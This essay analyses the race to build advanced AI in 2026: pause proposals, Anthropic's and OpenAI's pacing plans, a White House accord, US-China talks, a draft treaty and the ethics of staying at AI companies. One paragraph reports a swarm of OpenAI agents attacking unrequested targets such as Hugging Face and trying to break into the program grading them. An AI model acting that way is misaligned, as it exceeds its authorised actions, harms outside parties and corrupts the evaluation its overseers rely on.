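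In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls being haunted by the question of whether to work on AI at all. He decided that how dangerous AI is depends on how people build it, and that in a world with many capable builders, a careful one could make everybody safer. Anthropic put the argument more bluntly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, writing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It added that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

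Anthropic is supposed to improve its rivals through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race on both safety and speed, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are far from good enough.

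Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic has made AI safer on balance. One early episode suggests that a single company can do little by waiting. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

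Musk was the last to join the race, registering a new AI company in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. When he presented the company, xAI, that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. In 2025 he said he had dragged his feet until he realized that AI was being developed whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

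All three founders treated the other builders as a fact they couldn't change, and then became one of the builders that the next founder had to consider. People who said they feared a race therefore created some of the competition now cited as proof that nobody can stop. AI might still have arrived without them, since Google was working on it anyway.

### The pause nobody took

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

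No company paused, and no government forced one to. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced at its developers' conference that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. That month Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

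None of the companies offered to stop if the others did, though they would have risked little by saying so. The public evidence suggests that they didn't want to stop, rather than that they all wanted to but were afraid to go first. As a result, nobody found out whether they would have trusted each other to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. He argues that the models of that year could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

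This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause could also have given people time to train inspectors, pass laws and open talks with China, none of which needed a more capable model. Amodei himself complains about the slowness of politics in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, there was a strong case for getting them to start early.

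### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

After the letter, some companies wrote down conditions under which they would stop. Anthropic went furthest. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it set the level of protection required for each level of capability, and said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI, but not for ordinary competition.

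Anthropic replaced this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risks acceptable. The stricter measures are on the industry list, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own if it can't meet them. Instead, it committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

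Anthropic's main reason was competition. It wrote that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". *Time* also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

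Another reason Anthropic gave was that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also said that probably no company could put some of the highest safeguards in place without government help, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined these safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

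OpenAI had already allowed for a similar retreat. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic replaced a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did with one that mostly depends on what they do. A conditional promise is sensible in an assurance game if the others make one too and everyone can check that the promises are kept. In February 2026 neither condition was met. A sceptic could add that the original promise required no sacrifice while the models were weak, and that Anthropic dropped it as the models became powerful enough for the promise to matter. Both readings fit the documents. Anthropic says plainly that it could not rely on its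 rivals and that it was struggling to meet its own standards.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Later in the essay he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. So he thought people could not avoid the passage but could still choose its outcome. He also called the wealth at stake a trap, because a prize that large makes any restraint difficult. Quartz read the essay as both a threat assessment and a statement of Anthropic's position in the market.

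The pressure to go further came partly from employees. In July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to develop the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. By asking the government, they implied that they didn't expect their employers to manage it alone.

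Amodei took up the phrase in September. He wrote that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

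His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

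Amodei said the middle step would run into legal difficulties and need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under American competition law, even when they are meant to benefit the public. Here the companies do lack the power to act, but a government could give it to them by changing the law.

He said that pacing does not mean halting, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief.

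Only the first of these reasons concerns competition. Going by the other two, Amodei would refuse a treaty to stop AI permanently, even if every government offered it with perfect inspections. That makes AI an awkward example of Moloch, because he wants the result and regrets only the speed. He can truthfully say that the race keeps him from slowing down, but his refusal to stop is a choice that people can ask him to defend.

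### Who agreed with him, and what the White House did

Amodei's rivals quickly approved. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that both Altman and Musk responded favourably. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, added Google's AI laboratory to those who had joined him and called Amodei possibly the most annoying chief executive in the country.

The companies' public agreement was weak evidence about what any of them would do when a rival slowed down. Hunters who would all rather go after the stag might announce it, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same announcement just as naturally, because each of them also wants everyone else to hold back. The agreement did make it harder for any leading company to keep using the excuse that its competitors would never discuss slowing down.

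President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, 2026). Congress was in no hurry either, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Then on 29 September Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

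The accord is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei said the accord was only "a start".

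All of the signatories had endorsed something like Amodei's first step, but none had agreed to slow down. On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

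The accord also shows that the companies lack the power to fine one another. The government could fine them but chose not to, though it left the option open with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei asked Congress for such laws at the end of November, but his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### Whether the proposals are self-serving

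Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting Amodei set the pace. When Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

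This explanation is partly right. A rule that slows every company equally keeps them in the same order, which benefits the leader most. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a proposal that helped only the leader should have annoyed its competitors, and Altman and Musk welcomed it. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. It makes more sense to look at which rules Anthropic asks for, and whether it accepts any that hurt its own business.

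Anthropic's record on that test is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that a draft bill of Anthropic's, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei took a firmer line in the November essay, writing that a federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed strongly with both points.

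That essay proposes a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and include a way to pace the frontier as a whole. A company that expected to win by being less careful than its rivals would have little reason to want such a law, but one that is already fairly careful might want it very much, because its competitors would have to take on the same burdens. The fish farmers needed this kind of shared obligation to escape their prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's self-interest therefore doesn't count against the law unless the requirements are too weak to matter.

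### OpenAI's limits, and the trouble with measuring them

OpenAI answered with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman signed on 30 November. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved.

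Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. With this pledge they accept that not building it is an option, whereas Altman remarked in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. But in the same statement they call it imperative to go on building smarter AI, and they praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

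In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too quick, because a speed limit that rises when the road improves is still a limit if someone other than the driver decides when the road is good enough. Under the proposal, the laboratories would agree on the limits themselves, so the criticism holds unless outsiders get a say in when to raise them.

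Any limit also needs a number. A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 on a passage is, on average, as uncertain about each next word as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. If the perplexity falls to 3, the model has become better at predicting how the passage continues. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would fall from about 1.39 to 1.10 in this case.

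Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, though he knew they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Such knowledge makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing the figures and quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR. The employee was not sure perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, which misses gains in efficiency.

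Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss figures in return. In his description of Pachocki's idea, each laboratory would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He was eager to work on shared measures but thought a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

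The last objection is that companies could keep racing after they reached the limit. They build a model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. The loss comes only from pretraining, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning, and its rivals would have to do the same. Similarly, after a 1922 treaty limited their battleships, navies competed in heavy cruisers instead.

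Pacing could still work despite Kaplan's objections, but one number probably won't be enough, and a full agreement would also have to cover reinforcement learning. The exchange may matter more than the number. Two companies that compete for the same customers disclosed information they normally keep secret, the second in reply to the first and within two weeks. Trust in an assurance game usually starts this way, with one side taking a small risk that the other can reciprocate.

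### How much anybody has slowed down

Most of what the companies produced in 2026 was words. These are the steps that came with a length of time, or might have:

| Step | Length | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause requested in the 2023 letter | Six months | No company did it |
| Delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Under way |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Promised, as an experiment |
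| The same kind of wait, required by law | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Proposed by Amodei |
| Limits on capability relative to people | For the laboratories to agree | Proposed by OpenAI |

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is the only item on the list that was an actual slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had forced it to wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay used up nearly half of its lead.

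But a six-week delay at one company may not delay the technology by six weeks, because rivals can carry on and Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, describes the delay as being from November to January and cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, since investors were reacting to the whole essay, but it does count against the idea that the market instantly punishes any company that slows down.

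In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that waits of 14 days would gain little time. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits would then add 84 days, and he calls even this optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He compares Amodei's offer to a driver lost in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop the car.

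The same calculation gives a better result for the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. By his standard, the law might provide enough time, but the voluntary version would not. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days without any guarantee from its rivals, and thinks everybody should wait at least 60. The difference of 46 days or more is roughly the effect of the lack of trust, if Amodei means what he says. Otherwise, it shows how easy it is to recommend a law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

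Outsiders should soon be better able to tell whether a promise to slow down has had any effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these measurements to change if companies coordinate on pacing. So far there is no sign of an effect. In the charts Kaplan published, the loss of both companies' models keeps falling, and Amodei said he was writing in September because progress had sped up.

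### What the American government can stop

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Those 19 days were the longest interruption that government orders caused to any leading American company's models that year, and they were unrelated to pacing agreements. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

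The American government can stop its own companies from building advanced AI. This is an exception to step 2 of the inevitability argument, which holds that several parties can build advanced AI and none can stop the others. The Commerce Department needed no new law, treaty or consent from Anthropic to get a finished model withdrawn. Withdrawing a model is easier than preventing a company from training the next one, and the government was not trying to slow the race, but an administration that wanted to could act against the handful of companies involved.

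Whether the United States should slow down alone depends largely on China. *America First* points out that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down by itself. The usual objection is that China would overtake it. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 says that America and its allies are competing from a position of great strength and that their main task is not to squander it. It concludes that they should tighten controls on chips. One could equally conclude that they have some room to be careful. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei makes this point in his November essay.

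If China were nine months behind the United States and advancing as fast as the United States had been, the United States could stop for only nine months in total before losing its lead. Better chip controls would lengthen that time. A slowdown by one country can therefore provide a few months for safety research or negotiation, but it can't replace an agreement.

American politicians are reluctant to consider slowing down partly because the AI industry has urged them to race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration to tell the president that America must win the AI war. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. After years of hearing from industry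 leaders that losing is the only danger, the government now has to be persuaded otherwise by executives who want a slower race.

### Talks with China

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say which. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

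Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The closest precedent is from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel is still useful in an assurance game, because a government that learns quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Such a game is possible because both leaders say they want AI under human control, which suggests they would both hate to lose that control, but they have no way yet of checking on each other.

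Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, and these aims are in tension. A Chinese official may see a proposal to slow down that comes with a chip embargo as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Sakharov similarly expected Soviet leaders to see any American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb as a trick.

### A draft treaty

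An agreement would need to specify what is forbidden and how violations would be detected. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted one called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries in a halt lasting until people could develop AI without risking catastrophe.

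The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

To enforce this, the coalition would track the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a registered building where inspectors could check what it was doing. A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cheat with 1,600 chips would need only about 18 days, but that many chips are much harder to hide.

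Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Otherwise people would learn to do more with less computing power, and the limit on computing power would gradually become ineffective. This ban is the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to police, because the research doesn't need a dedicated facility. To enforce it, Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions, intelligence services, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If a country stays outside the treaty and builds anyway, members could start with trade restrictions, move on to sabotage and, as a last resort, use force.

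The mechanism suits the problem of trust well because it is designed for parties that do not trust each other. It would also require far more than any company proposes. Amodei and Altman both want to keep making AI more capable, and the draft would stop them at a level their companies passed years ago. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though new methods of building AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

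## Whether one person or company should stop when others will not

No treaty on superintelligence is in force, so people who work on AI but fear it have to decide what to do while the race goes on. Many reason that if they stopped, someone worse would take their place. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this excuse in 1973, using a case about weapons research.

### George and the keener chemist

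George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will push the research faster.

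In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Williams pointed out that this is an easy case for a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their good and bad consequences. On this view, George should take the job because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer at all.

Williams explained their doubt by saying that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. For utilitarians, George is as responsible for the research his rival would do as for his own. Williams thought this was an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant more than avoiding wrongdoing. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons is one of George's. If he has to give it up whenever somebody else is ready to do something worse, his actions no longer come from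 his own convictions.

Williams thought that consequences could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. So even on his view, someone who was sure of preventing a far greater disaster might have to do something terrible. People who stay at AI companies often believe they are in Jim's position, but unlike Jim, they are guessing what will happen if they refuse.

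George does good by taking the job only if he is less keen than his rival, so he must either work slowly on purpose for years or learn to do the job well. If he learns to do it well, his rival's zeal is no longer a reason for George to have the job. A safety researcher at an AI company is in a better position, because the company is paying for the work that is supposed to help.

### Beans, bullets and trapped miners

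Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* considers two excuses that are easy to confuse: that my contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else will do the thing if I don't.

Glover answered the claim about size by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, and each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one of the hundred beans on every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, if ten thousand people together bring superintelligence forward by a year, each has brought it forward by about 53 minutes on average,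 and none of them can count that as nothing.

The bean example doesn't refute the claim that someone who refuses will be replaced, because a job that George turns down goes to his rival, while a bean that a bandit leaves alone stays on the plate. Glover took this claim seriously because he judged acts largely by their consequences. His main reply was that people who make it tend to forget the side effects. Someone who refuses may encourage others to refuse, and they may influence others in turn. But if a refusal changed nothing, even indirectly, Glover saw little merit in refusing just to stay pure. Williams would have said that George's convictions still counted.

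In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Andy Matuschak, who designs software for reading and learning, recalls an acquaintance telling him that he was "just not that important" and that any acceleration he caused would be imperceptible. He thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but he found that his work also had side effects. Young designers look up to him, start-ups copy his ideas, and the copies attract investors who don't share his scruples. He decided not to show anyone his AI projects in progress until he was confident that they would do enough good to justify sharing them.

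Derek Parfit found a different mistake in the excuse that the harm would happen anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we look only at the difference each shot made, neither shooter harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

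Suppose three companies are building a dangerous AI, and any two would finish it if the third left. Each can correctly say that the AI would be built even if it left. But if all three stopped, nobody would build it, so they are responsible for it together, and the fact that the others would have continued does not excuse any of them.

Parfit did think that being replaceable can matter, though. In another of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is willing to help. I could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. I should go elsewhere, because someone else will take my place. What I ought to do depends partly on what others will do. A careful AI company can use this reasoning to justify staying in the race, but it has to show that the outcome would be worse if it left, not just that AI would be built anyway. Parfit's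 gunmen have no such defence, since neither improves anything by firing.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a company makes things better by staying in the race depends mainly on how much its exit would delay superintelligence and how much less careful the new leader would be. The following figures are made up to show how these two factors interact.

Suppose a company has a 40 per cent chance of building superintelligence first. The risk of disaster is 10 per cent if the company wins and 30 per cent if a rival does, because the company takes more care. While it stays in the race, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30, or 22 per cent. If it leaves, a rival is certain to win, but the technology arrives later. Each month of delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point because people use the time to prepare.

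The table shows the percentage risk of disaster. In the right-hand column, the company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, and its own AI would carry a 25 per cent risk.

| | Much more careful | Slightly more careful |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays | 22 | 28 |
| It leaves, causing 1 month's delay | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| It leaves, causing 6 months' delay | 27 | 27 |
| It leaves, causing 18 months' delay | 21 | 21 |

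The much more careful company should leave only if its exit would delay the technology by more than 16 months, and the slightly more careful one only if the delay would be more than four months. In general, leaving is better when the length of the delay times the value of each month is greater than the company's chance of winning times the extra risk if a rival wins instead.

Rivals might also be more careful with one fewer competitor, as they usually are in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the company's exit caused a six-month delay and also cut the rivals' risk from 30 to 25 per cent, the overall risk would be 22 per cent whether the much more careful company stayed or left.

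Nobody knows the real figures, and the people estimating them often have a salary or a reputation at stake. A company is likely to overrate its own carefulness, the figure that most strongly supports staying in the race. The calculation also leaves out Williams's objection, because George could accept every figure in such a table and still think he must not make the weapons.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

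On 31 October 2026, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", which defends people who stay at AI companies. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he uses it for the view that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. On this view, their employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on. Alexander complains that people who say this have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

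Alexander supports a global pause (Plan A) and thinks people should try for it first. His Plan C covers what to do if there is no global pause. Under it, the companies most concerned about safety get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree to pause among themselves and work on making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

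He argues that a global pause will probably not happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in Plan C, and that calls for unilateral stops damage that plan. A moral appeal only works on people who listen to it, and if everyone with scruples resigns, people without scruples will build the AI. "Meditations on Moloch" describes a similar case, in which rats that give up art outcompete those that don't.

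Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic version of this argument. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and the closer race would lead them all to take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

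Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is best but may well fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about what an individual should do. He writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should presumably stop, and needs a very good reason not to. He also argues that resigning and sounding the alarm works as a warning, and that pursuing one plan can help the other. For instance, politicians who understand the danger might make companies more careful even if there is no pause. He expects that moderate calls to stop do slightly more good than harm even for Plan C, though he is unsure and accepts that extreme ones could do harm.

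That seems the more sensible view of individual resignations. Alexander describes what would happen if the appeal persuaded every careful company and no others. When a few people leave and explain why, the laboratory still has safety staff, and what they say may be worth more than the work they would have done. Whether a whole company should leave is a harder question, because its rivals would gain much more.

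Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, says that people who expect superintelligence to go catastrophically wrong if companies race to build it are more likely to work on stopping the race. In the calculation above, if a careful company's AI had a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster and a careless one's had a 95 per cent chance, the careful company would have little reason to stay in the race.

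### Whether every competitor could follow the same plan

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he objects that Plan C is the opposite of the ethics Alexander once taught him, which was to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He quotes a 2010s essay in which Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Getting ahead in AI is a symmetric weapon. Buterin thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the cruder idea, popular among some American technologists, that "we are the good guys" and must therefore build the dangerous thing first.

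Buterin's objection is strong because nearly every AI company can describe itself as the careful one. If they all accelerate for that reason, none gains a lead and everyone has less time. Plan C depends on someone correctly judging which companies deserve the lead, and the companies are poor judges of this.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle whether one company should stop, because the answer depends on how we word the rule. The race would end if everyone followed the rule "stop building dangerous AI", but under "build only if others are building" it could either end or continue for ever, since every company would be obeying the rule in both cases. Matuschak had a similar difficulty writing a rule about inventions that put people out of work. "Do not invent tools which displace jobs" would have forbidden the steam engine, but a rule with enough exceptions to be reasonable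 was impossible to apply.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes four comparisons Alexander made in reply to Buterin on Twitter. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out so that Republicans win. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He wants all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but doesn't think one should disarm while its enemies stay armed. He considers Twitter terrible, but stays because bad people would dominate it if good people left. He says he has never argued that the better side should surrender when negotiations fail.

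Ben Pace replied with two comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming itself to do so first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government managed to stop the cartels, it would surely arrest the citizens too. In the other, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. Its opponents build a second network that kills people in the same way, and promise to fix it once everybody has joined.

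In Pace's comparisons, unlike Alexander's, the better side's own product could cause the disaster. Ukraine's army isn't at risk of wiping out Ukraine by accident. Nuclear weapons can protect a country for decades without being used, because they deter attack, but a company that builds superintelligence and loses control of it protects nobody.

Alexander could fairly reply that the Mexican government in Pace's first example can stop both groups, and nobody doubts that it should. An AI company or one of its employees does not have that power. The social networks are a closer comparison for them, and even Alexander's own example of Twitter should make him uneasy. If everyone who hates Twitter stays to keep it from getting worse, they keep it going, much as the citizens in his essay on Moloch went on giving themselves electric shocks.

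### Whether a lead buys back the time it costs

Plan C works only if the benefit of a careful company's lead is greater than the harm done by racing to get it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's rivals would build superintelligence in 36 months if it didn't compete, and would release it at once. If it competes, it spurs them on and they learn from its products, so they need only 24 months. The company finishes in 18 and spends its six-month lead on safety. The world then has 24 months to prepare instead of 36, though researchers spend the last six working with a very advanced system. For the race to have been worthwhile, each of those six months must be worth at least three ordinary months of preparation.

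That is possible if Amodei is right that researchers learn little about safety from weak models. But the final months would help less with treaties and inspections, which mainly take time. The company would also have to recognize when to stop, then hold back an extremely valuable product while its competitors caught up. If it used its lead to make money or to build something still more powerful, the world would have lost a year with no gain in safety.

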